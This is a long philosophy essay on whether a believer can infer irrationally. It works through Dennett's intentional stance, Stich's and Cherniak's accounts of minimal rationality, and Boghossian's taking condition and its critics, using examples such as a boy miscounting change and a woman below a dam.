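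Jago accepts Dennett's reply for a plain slip like the boy's, but argues that it fails when someone goes wrong for lack of time or memory. Suppose a chess player could force a win, but has only a minute to think and can't look far enough ahead to see it. He knows the rules and can see the board, so he has all the information he needs. If we follow Dennett's method and treat him as perfectly rational, we will predict that he finds the winning moves every time. Yet we can easily explain why he missed them, and he may well say afterwards that he would have found them with more time. By the same method, we should expect students to do very well in their first logic exam, and anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic to believe all its theorems.

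### The soft line

On the soft line, an observer admits that real believers fall short of ideal rationality, and describes each by how they depart from it. She starts with a theory of perfectly rational systems, works out versions with particular weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and finds out by experiment which version best predicts what the boy does.

In his 1971 paper, Dennett imagined a creature that follows modus ponens on some subjects but not on others. Modus ponens is the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". The creature might, for example, use it to think about food but not about weather. When it believes that there are berries on a bush, and that if there are berries there is something to eat, it concludes that there is something to eat, but when it believes that the sky is dark, and that if the sky is dark it will rain, it doesn't conclude that it will rain.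 Dennett proposed to replace modus ponens on the creature's list of rules with narrower rules, one for each subject on which it makes the inference.

More generally, we can describe a thinker by a set of transformations, *T*, that lead from some beliefs to others. A perfectly rational thinker's *T* would contain every valid transformation. An actual thinker's *T* contains fewer, but it can't be empty if the thinker is to count as an intentional system. Since Dennett granted that some of the transformations may be invalid, the boy's *T* could contain one that leads from "she gave me a quarter" and "a glass costs 12 cents" to "I owe her 11 cents".

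This looks very much like a coherent description of someone who reasons badly, and Dennett gave it in the same paper in which he said no such description was possible. He worried that nothing justifies choosing one imperfect set of rules as the standard for belief, since he thought a theory of belief can't set a permitted level of error. But the customer can describe how the boy subtracts, and say that he does it wrongly, without trying to set a standard for belief.

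Dennett later moved further towards the soft line. In passages that Stich quotes, he granted that we don't predict our neighbours from pure reason alone, "like mad Leibnizians", but also rely on our experience of people. He even accepted that in practice we predict lapses, as when someone says that a chess player will forget about a knight once the queen moves. But he considered these loose generalisations, and insisted that everything we learn this way is added to a framework of norms.

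Jago doubts that we can start with perfect rationality and work down, for example by giving a thinker every consequence of her beliefs and then removing the ones that take the most steps to reach. A mathematician who has spent months on a theorem believes things in her own field that take many steps to reach, but may not believe much simpler things in a neighbouring field, so no single cut-off fits her. Jago would instead start with a small set of beliefs and add the ones that a thinker with limited time and memory could reach from them.

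Working upwards suits the chess player because he missed a conclusion, but the boy drew a wrong one. To describe him, we have to add an invalid rule as well as leave out valid ones, whichever end we start from. Once we do that, an intentional system no longer has to be rational throughout, so the soft line can't support the argument that nothing can infer irrationally.

Stich also doubted that anyone knows what the ideal is. Should Descartes have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets round? When an insect flies past a frog, should the frog believe that there is an insect on its right, or only that there is food there? If this kind of insect gives frogs indigestion, should the frog believe that too? We have little idea how to answer such questions, or even what they mean. This is a strong objection to a general theory of what every creature should believe, but it matters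 less at the lemonade stand, because we can use arithmetic to work out exactly what the boy should have concluded.

### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich proposed dropping the ideal and comparing other people with ourselves instead. When Stich says that someone believes that it is raining, he means that the person is in a state similar to the one that would lead *him* to say, sincerely, "It is raining." The two states are similar partly because they lead to similar inferences. He took the idea from Quine, who wrote that we report what others think by imagining ourselves in their state of mind and saying what comes naturally.

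How similar the two states have to be depends on why we are asking. Dennett gave the example of a murder in Trafalgar Square. Jacques shoots Pierre, Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four men believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their experiences are so different that Dennett doubted they share a single inner state. Stich replied that their states only have to be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

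Stich illustrated the account with two employees at a factory. Oscar is an engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. Three years after an explosion, a board of inquiry asks him why he didn't prevent it. An expert testifies that Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. But nobody could have known this at the time, because a Cambridge professor only proved the theorem connecting the data with the equation six months after the accident. This gives Oscar an excellent defence, which he would not have if people believed everything that follows from their beliefs.

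Otto has a simpler job. He has memorised a list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. We would suspect that he was asleep, hadn't learned the list, or had a sinister motive. Suppose he insists that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Nobody would accept this as an excuse, and we would find it hard even to believe him.

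Oscar and Otto both failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed, so both fall short of perfect rationality. We readily describe Oscar as believing the data without seeing what they implied, but Otto's story makes us doubt that he had the beliefs he reports. According to Stich, this is because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. It could equally be because Otto's conclusion is much easier to draw. Someone who thinks a believer must make the easy inferences, but not the hard ones, would say the same things about both men. To tell the two theories apart, we need a thinker who finds different inferences easy than we do.

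A creature might see at once whether a ten-digit number is prime, but take an hour to subtract 12 from 25 and often get it wrong. It might still trade sensibly, check its change with a machine because it knows its weakness, and avoid dangers as well as we do. We can't imagine having a mind like that, but it would be strange to conclude that the creature has no beliefs about numbers when we can use those beliefs to predict what it will do. This is a reason to judge it by how well it acts on what it believes rather than by its likeness to us.

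Stich could answer that such a creature may well have beliefs, and that we only lack a comfortable way of saying what they are. His *Replies to Critics* describes the ascription of content as vague, dependent on context and relative to the observer. A second creature of the same kind could therefore describe the first one's beliefs without difficulty.

This makes the similarity account a plausible theory of how people talk about belief, which is all Stich meant it to be. It is less helpful for deciding which systems *have* beliefs, because whether we can imagine being in a creature's place depends partly on us.

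### Rats, toads and natural selection

Defenders of the hard line can also appeal to evolution. If natural selection has made people almost perfectly rational, mistakes like the boy's are rare, and little is lost by saying that they can't be described in terms of beliefs. Dennett made an even stronger claim in his 1971 paper, arguing that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless it were a capacity to believe truths, and so "a false belief system is a conceptual impossibility". Stich had already objected that rats learn to avoid harmless food because it is safer to do so, and his fuller discussion deals with two replies.

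The rats Stich describes learned rather selectively, which counts against the objection that their habit is too crude to tell us anything about inference. They avoided a flavour even when the radiation came 12 hours after the meal, but they developed no dislike of the cage in which they had eaten, or of food pellets of a particular size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they were more likely to avoid the unfamiliar one than the one they had eaten last. They behaved as if they had worked out which food had made them ill, although the cause was the radiation.

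One could also reply that the rats acquired an aversion, not a belief, so they never inferred anything. Stich answered that this misses the point, because if selection can produce aversions to foods that are mostly harmless, it can also produce ways of forming beliefs that usually give wrong answers but give right ones when it matters most.

The rat example doesn't show that selection could produce a mind that is wrong about nearly everything. A rat with false beliefs about where to find food, water and cats would soon die. So evolved creatures may be right about most things that matter to them. But the hard line requires much more than this, because a single unreliable way of reasoning can produce any number of bad inferences.

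Stich's second objection was that a way of reasoning that usually gives true beliefs can still be irrational in some situations. His example is a species of toad that learns to avoid a foul-tasting millipede after trying it once. If someone rolls small metal pellets past the same toad, it swallows them one after another until it is too heavy to jump. The pellets don't taste bad, so it never learns to avoid them. Eating any small moving thing that hasn't tasted bad before works well in the wild, but Stich was inclined to say that it is still the wrong way to decide about pellets. He admitted that many people would say they have no idea what is rational for a toad, so he turned to human examples.

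One of these came from an anthropologist's account of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who treated ringworm with chicken droppings and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush monkey. The droppings look like ringworm, and the monkey's jerky movements resemble a seizure. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross attributed such remedies to a habit of expecting causes to resemble their effects, and they found the same habit in modern Western ideas about crime, disease and success. Stich allowed that the habit may have served early hunter-gatherers well, though it is a poor way to find the cause of epilepsy.

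The hard line has to be true of people as they are now, so a defender can't support it by saying that such habits are rational in the setting in which they evolved. Stich was not sure whether they are rational in that setting. Our distant ancestors didn't have to work out the change from a quarter, so there is no reason to expect that natural selection has made the boy good at it.

The last way to save the argument is to define a rational way of reasoning as whatever way natural selection favours. Every evolved creature then reasons rationally by definition, except when something in it breaks down. Stich pointed out that we could then no longer use logic and probability theory to work out what a creature ought to believe, since selection sometimes favours ways of thinking that violate both. The customer at the lemonade stand, for example, could no longer work out what the boy ought to believe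 about her change by subtracting 12 from 25. We would have to study a creature's body, surroundings and history instead, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary. The definition also wouldn't refute the psychologists, who had claimed that people break the rules of logic and probability, not that people reason in ways that didn't evolve.

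## A person who never concludes that the dam will break

Suppose someone tells us that a woman believes both that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining. She is standing below the dam, believes she will drown if it breaks, and wants to live. Yet she never concludes that the dam will break, and she wouldn't no matter how badly she needed to know. Cherniak used a case like this to work out how much rationality a believer needs.

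If she drew the obvious conclusion, we would expect her to run. Because she doesn't draw it, she has no reason to run, and if she leaves the valley, it will be on a whim or for an unrelated reason, such as getting lunch. Our best guess is that she will do whatever she would have done without the two beliefs, so saying that she has them doesn't help us predict what she will do.

Ascribing beliefs to people is usually far more useful than this. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "Fire!", and she runs straight to the photograph. Holmes expects this because he knows that she wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. He also assumes that she will infer from the two that she must save it. Without that assumption, he would have no reason to expect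 his plan to work.

The ascription still predicts what the woman below the dam will *say*, since she will agree that it is raining if we ask her. Cherniak allowed for this exception but thought it a small one. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, who hold that a disposition to feel convinced is enough for belief, could say that she has both beliefs but does nothing with them. We can't refute them by appealing to prediction, because a state might exist even if it is no use for predicting anything. To rule out her beliefs, we need the further premise that a belief is at least partly a state that guides what one does. People normally use the word this way, as when we explain why someone ran by saying that she believed the dam would break.

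### None, all or some

Cherniak considered three answers to the question of how much rationality belief requires: none, perfect rationality, or some.

If belief requires no rationality, people might believe whatever statements they would affirm. Bertrand Russell held a version of this view, on which believing something is having it in mind with a feeling of assent. The woman would then believe what she affirms, even if she also affirmed that the dam won't break. Cherniak rejected this view because it would leave our everyday success in predicting one another unexplained. He remarked that whenever he steps onto a pedestrian crossing, he is betting his life on what a driver sees, believes and wants.

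If belief requires perfect rationality, a believer does everything that, according to her beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. Holmes's opponent would then have no beliefs, because she, like everyone else, is sometimes forgetful or careless. Hoek adds in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that a perfectly rational person would never need a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube as soon as she saw it.

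That leaves the answer that belief requires some rationality. Cherniak spelled it out as a set of conditions that anything with beliefs and desires must meet:

- It would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs make appropriate to its desires.
- It would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem useful by its own lights. This is the minimal inference condition.
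- If inconsistencies arose among its beliefs, it would eliminate some of them, but not necessarily all. This is the minimal consistency condition.
- It would not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate to its beliefs and desires.

The woman fails the minimal inference condition if she treats all her beliefs as she treats the two about the dam. The condition also requires that the inferences be useful. Someone might reason from "it is raining" to "it is raining and it is raining", and then to "it is raining and it is raining and it is raining". Each step is sound, but a person who made only such inferences would be no easier to predict than the woman.

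The consistency condition has a similar purpose. If someone might hold any number of contradictory beliefs, we could never expect her to act on one of them, because she might act on its opposite instead.

The ban on too many inappropriate actions excludes a creature that behaves at random. Given enough time, such a creature will sometimes run uphill when it rains, as if it believed the dam would break, and sometimes lie down below the dam in a storm, as if it believed the dam was safe. Without the ban, we could credit it with any beliefs we liked by picking out the actions that fit them.

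### What perfect consistency would cost

Cherniak argued that perfect rationality is impossible for any mind with limited time and memory, even one that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe. Every belief has infinitely many logical consequences, and most of them are too long to state in a lifetime.

Even keeping one's beliefs consistent would take too long. Suppose the woman forms a third belief, that the dam will not break. One way to check whether her three beliefs are consistent is to list every combination of truth and falsity for the statements they contain. There are two statements, "it is raining" and "the dam will break", so there are four combinations. None of them makes all three beliefs true, so the beliefs are inconsistent.

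Each new independent statement doubles the number of combinations, because it could be either true or false in every combination so far. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need these times for the complete list:

| Independent statements | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
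| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer would not help much. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagined one that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the big bang, it could not have finished the list for 138 statements. A person's general knowledge is much larger, and Cherniak guessed that it might run to 100,000 entries.

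There are often quicker methods than listing every combination. People solve problems of this kind when they check whether the requirements for a conference timetable are consistent, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Nobody has ruled out a method that is fast in every case. But reasoning that involves "all" and "some" has a stricter limit. As Cherniak points out, Alonzo Church proved that no step-by-step procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it follows from given premises. A perfect logician would therefore have to do something that no computer could do, however fast.

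Cherniak thought that even a weaker ideal, which requires a believer to draw only the *useful* conclusions, demands far too much. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Many mathematicians had wanted all their lives to know whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. None had found out when Cherniak wrote, but nobody thought this meant that they didn't believe the axioms.

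Aiming for ideal rationality would also be foolish. If the woman stopped to check whether her belief about the rain was consistent with everything else she believed, she would drown before she finished.

### Three illegal moves

Dennett would object to any standard short of perfection, as he did when he drew a comparison to chess players who regularly make three illegal moves without noticing. No "Official Tolerance Rule" permits those moves, and similarly, someone who refuses to accept a consequence of his beliefs has no rule to excuse him.

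Dennett concluded from this that if we want to describe how these players actually behave, we should stop talking about chess moves and talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board. Likewise, if we want to describe how believers actually behave, we should stop talking about beliefs.

Cherniak's answer separates two standards. He held that a person *ought* to make every sound inference that is feasible for her and useful by her own lights, but that she needs to make only some of these to have beliefs at all. If the woman's neighbour is busy with a crying baby and forgets about the dam for an hour, he has failed to make an inference that he ought to have made. The lower standard lets us say that he believed the dam would break in the rain and forgot to act on it, but it doesn't excuse his mistake.

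So the chess comparison doesn't rule out a lower standard, but Dennett could still ask where it lies. He wanted to know what would justify choosing one set of required inferences "for earthlings, or for ten-year-old girls". Cherniak replied that psychology would justify the choice, because the standard for each kind of reasoner depends on which inferences are feasible for it and on how its memory works.

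### What a reasoner can manage

Some inferences are easier than others, and failing to make an easy one counts more heavily against having the belief. Cherniak expected people to infer "if the dam doesn't break, it isn't raining" from "if it rains, the dam will break" fairly easily. He contrasted this with an inference about "all" and "some" that few people could follow without training. If an inference would take a person longer than the universe will last, failing to make it doesn't count against her at all.

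He may have overestimated how easy his example is. Wason's students needed a very similar inference to see why they should turn over the 7, and most of them didn't turn it over. But experiments can correct any such mistake, and it doesn't affect his claim that the standard should depend on which inferences people find easy.

Memory matters because people can think about only a few things at once. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a man called Smith who holds a lighted match near the opening of a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. Smith is not suicidal. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol, and his unwillingness to touch the tip of the match shows that he knows it is lit. But he is looking for a source of light, so what he knows about starting fires doesn't come to mind.

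Cherniak says that Smith believed all along that a flame can ignite petrol, but failed to think of it at the tank. This is simpler than denying that he believed it at that moment, which would mean that he believed it when he lit a bonfire, stopped believing it at the tank, and believed it again when someone shouted at him.

We would judge Smith more strictly if he had both facts in mind. Suppose someone asks him whether flames ignite petrol and whether his match is lit, and he says yes to both but sees no danger. We would think he was joking or hadn't understood the questions. Cherniak concludes that minimal rationality has a lenient standard for stored beliefs and a stricter one for active beliefs, the ones a person is thinking about. He argues that this difference applies to any thinker, human or not, whose stored beliefs don't interact. Such a thinker can correct her mistakes and draw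 useful conclusions only when the relevant beliefs come to mind together, so she has to reason better with active beliefs than with stored ones, or she couldn't keep her beliefs in order at all.

Even a better memory could not remove all such lapses. Searching everything she knows before each decision would take too long, so a person has to store related beliefs together and look only where the answer is likely to be. This usually works, but she will miss connections between beliefs stored under different headings.

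If the woman had never considered the two facts about the dam together, she would be like Smith, and we could accept that she believed both. But she doesn't draw the conclusion even when she is thinking about both facts and her life depends on it.

This answers much of Dennett's question, but not all of it. He had pointed out that we can't use evidence about the brain to decide which standard to use, because we can't say which beliefs a brain state carries until we have decided that its owner is rational enough to have beliefs. Psychology has the same problem. To find out which inferences the woman can make, we have to know what she believes, which we can't know without assuming that she can make some inferences. In practice, psychologists get around this by starting with inferences that nearly everyone makes and revising their assumptions as they go.

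The standard also can't depend entirely on the reasoner's abilities. If something were wrong with the woman's brain and no inference were feasible for her, she would meet a standard that required only what she could do. A sandbag would meet it too, since it can't make inferences either. Cherniak's conditions avoid this result because they require every believer to make *some* useful inferences, whatever its psychology is like.

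Hoek fairly complains that accounts like this set only a vague or arbitrary boundary on how many inferences a believer must make. Knowing which inferences are easy for humans doesn't tell us how many of them a person can miss and still have beliefs. Cherniak was content with a vague boundary. We can warn a guest not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing exactly how much weight would break it, and we can often tell that someone has beliefs without knowing exactly how much irrationality would rule them out.

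### The argument with a lower standard

If we replace perfect rationality with minimal rationality, the argument that nothing can infer irrationally becomes:

1. A system has beliefs only if one can treat it as an intentional system.
2. An intentional system is minimally rational. Among other things, it draws enough of the sound and useful inferences open to it for its beliefs to help us predict what it does.
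3. A system that draws almost no such inferences is not minimally rational.
4. So a system that draws almost no such inferences has no beliefs.
5. Inference generates beliefs, so whatever infers has beliefs.
6. So a system that draws almost no sound and useful inferences makes no inferences at all.

The conclusion is no longer absurd, because the argument now starts from something that hardly ever infers well, and such a thing may not infer at all. The original argument started from something that infers badly and concluded that it doesn't infer, so one of its premises had to be false. The new argument doesn't apply to the students who failed the card test, the boy at the lemonade stand or Smith with his match, because they all draw thousands of sound inferences every day.

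It does exclude a system that makes many bad inferences and almost no good ones. Suppose the woman reasons from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining" to "the dam is safe", and makes mistakes of this kind about everything. If she does so regularly, we can predict her quite well, because we know she will have her picnic below the dam whenever it rains. This is a problem for the claim that beliefs predict nothing without sound inferences, since the inferences only have to be regular.

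The best answer is that we have described her beliefs wrongly. If she always picnics below the dam in the rain, we have little reason to say that she thinks rain will break it. Her behaviour fits the belief that rain makes the dam safer, and someone with that belief would be reasoning well. We can't explain away the boy's subtraction in this way, because he gets most things right, including what a quarter is worth, and this settles what he believes about the coins clearly enough for his answer to be a mistake. If someone got everything wrong, we would have no clear beliefs from which to start interpreting them.

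### Could a believer do without modus ponens?

The inference that the woman fails to make is an instance of modus ponens. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak left open whether anything with beliefs must be able to make this inference. His companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), answers that a rational agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular one.

Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, finds this hard to accept because it would allow a creature to be good at advanced logic but unable to get from "A and B" to "A". He argues that anyone who makes inferences with some understanding of what they are doing needs at least modus ponens. To understand an inference, one has to see that its conclusion depends on its premises. That means grasping a connection of the form "given this, that" between them, and being ready to accept the conclusion once one accepts the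 premises. Someone who accepts A, grasps such a connection between A and B, and so concludes B is using modus ponens. The connection need not be the "if" of logic textbooks, which many people find difficult.

This is a plausible account of reflective reasoning, but it leaves out simpler minds. Evnine sets aside systems that merely acquire some beliefs on the basis of others, as a calculating machine might. A mouse that sees a cat on the left and goes right may have no thoughts about what depends on what. Dennett pointed out that we can describe the mouse as following a rule that takes it directly from seeing the cat to the decision, so we needn't ascribe to it the belief "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left". The argument therefore shows at most that reflective reasoners need modus ponens, and a creature might have beliefs without being a reflective reasoner.

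Hoek suggests that if any inference comes automatically with a belief, it is the one from "A and B" to "A". If Jill believes that tigers and zebras are striped, she believes that tigers are striped, and it is doubtful that she needs to infer this. On this view, the step is indispensable to believing that both animals are striped only because that belief includes the belief about tigers. A creature that never believed anything of the form "A and B" would not need the step.

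Something similar may be true of modus ponens and conditional beliefs. The woman might put up an umbrella when it rains, which would be a good reason to say that she believes it is raining. She might also see in the evening that the dam is still standing and conclude that it hasn't rained. She would then be using "if it rains, the dam will break", and we might hesitantly say that she believes it. But if she could never conclude from the rain that the dam will break, or act as if it will, even with both the rain and the conditional in mind, she couldn't use the belief for its main purpose. It would be more accurate to say that she has many ordinary beliefs, including one about the weather, and has memorised a sentence about the dam.

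## A man whose cheerful thoughts trigger gloomy ones

The woman below the dam has two beliefs that should lead her to a third but don't. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes a depressed man with almost the opposite problem. Whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought reliably causes the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

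The main example of inference in Boghossian (2012), *What is inference?*, is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. This takes hardly any time or effort, so speed can't be what disqualifies the gloomy man from inferring. In both cases, one thought causes another because of what the first thought is about.

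Many inferences start from something that is no evidence for the conclusion, so the fact that having fun is no evidence of suffering is not enough to rule out an inference in the gloomy man's case. A gambler who sees a coin land tails five times and concludes that heads is due has made an inference, though a bad one. A sensible connection between two thoughts is also not enough to make the step from one to the other an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine someone who eats a banana every morning and spends the evenings thinking about it. In time, "I will eat a banana tomorrow" triggers "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" by habit alone. The connection is sensible because bananas are yellow, but the habit would trigger the second thought even if they weren't.

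So the gloomy man hasn't reasoned at all, even badly. Perhaps every inference requires something he lacks, but it can't be good reasoning, because the gambler makes an inference while reasoning badly.

### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian's account of the missing ingredient begins with Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. Valaris's *What Reasoning Might Be* quotes Frege's definition of inferring as making a judgment because we are aware of other truths that justify it. The gloomy man doesn't fit this definition, since he doesn't think that his fun justifies anything. But taken literally, the definition also excludes anyone who reasons from a false premise or from premises that don't support the conclusion, so it makes the gambler's inference impossible.

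Boghossian amended the definition to allow for both kinds of mistake. Under the amended version, called the taking condition, a thinker who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Someone who misremembers last night's weather can meet this condition, and so can the gambler, because he only has to *take* the five tails to support his conclusion.

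On this view, people can infer badly, but even the worst reasoner has to treat something as a reason. Smithies notes in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that Boghossian sets no limit in advance on how irrational an inference can be. The taking condition does rule out some inferences, but not because they are irrational. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, yet nobody can infer it from them in one step, because nobody can see in one step that they support it. Since the condition excludes this valid step but allows the gambler's invalid one, it gives little support to the view that only rational systems can infer.

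Boghossian's main argument for the condition starts from the fact that we hold people responsible for their reasoning. We blame them for jumping to conclusions, but not for bad digestion, which they don't control. He infers that reasoning is something we do, with the aim of working out what we have reason to believe, and that we can only do it if we have some view about what supports what.

Another argument starts from an odd remark: "My horoscope promised great things, so I will pass the test, but horoscopes are no evidence about tests." The speaker seems to contradict herself, which is easy to explain if anyone who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, thinks any theory of inference has to explain this oddity.

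### Achilles and the Tortoise

The taking condition runs into a puzzle from 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a tortoise who accepts two statements about a triangle but won't accept what follows from them:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

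Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks it to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and months later Achilles is still writing, having recorded more than a thousand steps. However many premises a thinker accepts, she still has to *move* from them to the conclusion, and she can't do that by accepting another premise.

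Suppose the person who thinks about the wet streets also believes that her premises support her conclusion. If this belief is one more premise, she is in the Tortoise's position. If it isn't a premise, we still have to explain how she acquired it and how it leads her to the conclusion.

A thinker can't have learned separately for each inference that its premises support its conclusion, because she can make any number of new inferences. She presumably works this out from a general principle, but working it out is another inference, and she must take the premises of that one to support its conclusion too. If she instead relies directly on the principle, she has to apply it by reasoning that steps of this kind are good, that this is a step of this kind, and therefore that this step is good, which is also an inference.

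Boghossian at first responded that following a rule is a basic ability that we can't explain in simpler terms. He later offered an answer to each half of the problem. The thinker has a vivid impression that her premises support her conclusion, so she doesn't infer that they do. She also doesn't need a further inference to act on this impression, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left doesn't stop to reason when it does.

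Both answers have problems. Valaris describes Tom, who believes that certain spots on a person's face are a demon's mark and mean that the person will soon die. Tom sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of a fatal disease, so they are evidence for Tom's conclusion. His conclusion is still unjustified, because he has no good reason to take the spots as evidence. But impressions can't be justified or unjustified, so Valaris thinks that takings must be more like beliefs. If he is right, we again need to explain how a thinker comes to have them.

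Smithies replies that the tennis player does make an inference, though not a conscious one. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left *and* intends to hit a backhand if it does, which is the pattern of modus ponens.

Wright (2013) gives the most damaging reply in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*. If a taking can lead someone to a conclusion without any further inference, then at least one rational step in her thinking doesn't require a taking. We then have no reason to deny that the original inference could have been such a step.

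### Inferring without the taking

Wright suggests that a person infers when she accepts a conclusion *for the reason that* she accepts the premises. He compares this with ordinary action, such as a woman going to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Her desire and belief are her reasons for going, but she doesn't need to think that they are good reasons. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without knowing what a reason is. Wright admits that he can't say what it is to act for one reason and not another, so we would still need an account of that to know what the missing ingredient in inference is.

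McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from merely treating them as if they did. A dog that runs onto a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough to bear its weight, though it may never have thought about thickness. They accept that anyone who infers treats her premises as supporting her conclusion, and that it is irrational to do this while denying that they support it. They think this is enough to explain why the remark about the horoscope is odd. It would be just as odd to say "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is". Yet nobody concludes from this that every belief comes with a second belief about reasons, since the second would then need a third.

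The remark also suggests a way to tell the gloomy man from someone who infers. He can say, "I'm having fun, there is so much suffering in the world, and the first is no evidence for the second", without sounding odd. But once the gambler admits that five tails are no evidence for heads, he has to give up his conclusion or find another reason for it.

Smithies thinks the example needs more detail. The man probably believed all along that the world is full of suffering, and having fun only reminds him of it. If he instead forms a new belief on the spot, it is no longer obvious that he hasn't made a wildly irrational inference. Smithies also argues that taking one thing to support another wouldn't turn an association between them into an inference. Suppose the man takes his fun to be evidence of suffering, and this triggers, by association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. He has not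 inferred that he is king. The same inputs could trigger the belief about suffering in the same way, and he wouldn't have inferred that either, even though he took his fun to support it.

So the taking has to cause the conclusion in the right way, and Boghossian doesn't explain what that way is. His critics don't either, but their account leaves only one thing unexplained, while his leaves two. Another problem is that the taking comes too late in one common kind of reasoning. According to Smithies, we sometimes test an argument by supposing that its premises are true and seeing whether we are inclined to draw the conclusion. Our readiness to draw it then leads us to believe that the premises support it.

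### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to explain the right kind of causation by looking at how minds work. They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one thought to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- Both thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do and pictures don't.
- A rule built into the system leads from thoughts with the first structure to thoughts with the second.
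- Nothing else intervenes to produce the step.

A rule is built in if the system follows it whenever the rule applies, unless something below the level of thought prevents this, such as a brain injury or a lack of memory. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, just as a calculator doesn't need a written statement of the rules of addition. This avoids Carroll's regress, because the rule is never a premise.

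The gloomy man's step depends on an association instead. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that evidence can change inferences but not associations. If you found out that bananas are really red and that someone had been tricking you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it's a banana. But if you had come to associate Donald Trump's presidency with the eventual explosion of the sun, learning that the two are unrelated wouldn't break the association. You would have to keep encountering one without the other. Similarly, telling the gloomy man that fun is no evidence of suffering won't help, but a long run of parties without gloomy thoughts might.

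This works better as a general description of inference than as a test for each case. The people who were given invented scores for spotting real suicide notes presumably inferred their ability from those scores, yet they partly kept that belief after the scores were discredited.

Experiments suggest that bare inference can happen without awareness. In one that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, people saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to notice. This primed people for q, the conclusion that follows by modus ponens. Flashing q instead did not prime them for p. If the sentence had simply led people to associate p with q, the priming should have worked in both directions.

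A *rich* inferential transition is a bare one that the person is also disposed to endorse by thinking "this, therefore that". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician whose theory implies that modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still moves from "apples are red" and "if something is red, it is coloured" to "apples are coloured", but she wouldn't endorse this step. She infers without taking her premises to support her conclusion in any sense she would accept.

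### When the built-in rule is invalid

This account may seem to leave little room for bad inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a person who goes from thinking that apples are red to thinking that they are coloured makes an inference only if she also has the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise, she has only made an association. If we treat the gambler the same way, he reasons validly from the false belief that heads is due after five tails. They also define misinference as a performance error, in which a malfunction or outside interference stops a rule from working normally. Every apparent bad inference then seems to be an association, a breakdown or a valid inference from a false premise, which is close to what Dennett's hard line implies.

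But the three conditions for a bare inferential transition don't require the built-in rules to be good ones. Suppose a mind has this pattern built in: if it rained, the streets are wet; it didn't rain; so the streets aren't wet. This pattern, called denying the antecedent, is invalid because a burst pipe could also have wet the streets. It still meets all three conditions, since it depends on the structure of the thoughts as much as modus ponens does, and a mind with this rule would infer badly whenever the rule worked properly.

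Cohen denied that this could happen in normal people, while Stich thought it very likely. The evidence on which inference rules people actually have is mixed. The flashed sentences suggest that people have modus ponens built in but not the reverse step, from "if p then q" and q to p. Yet people under time pressure often accept invalid arguments that use "if", perhaps because they apply a bad rule, read "if" as "only if", or look for the best explanation of the facts instead of trying to deduce anything.

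Wright finds built-in fallacies harder to accommodate. He thinks basic rules of inference are part of what it is to have beliefs. This can't be true of denying the antecedent, since nobody needs to commit a fallacy to have beliefs. Wright admits that some children and adults are inclined to reason this way, and that he can't yet say what makes their reasoning inference.

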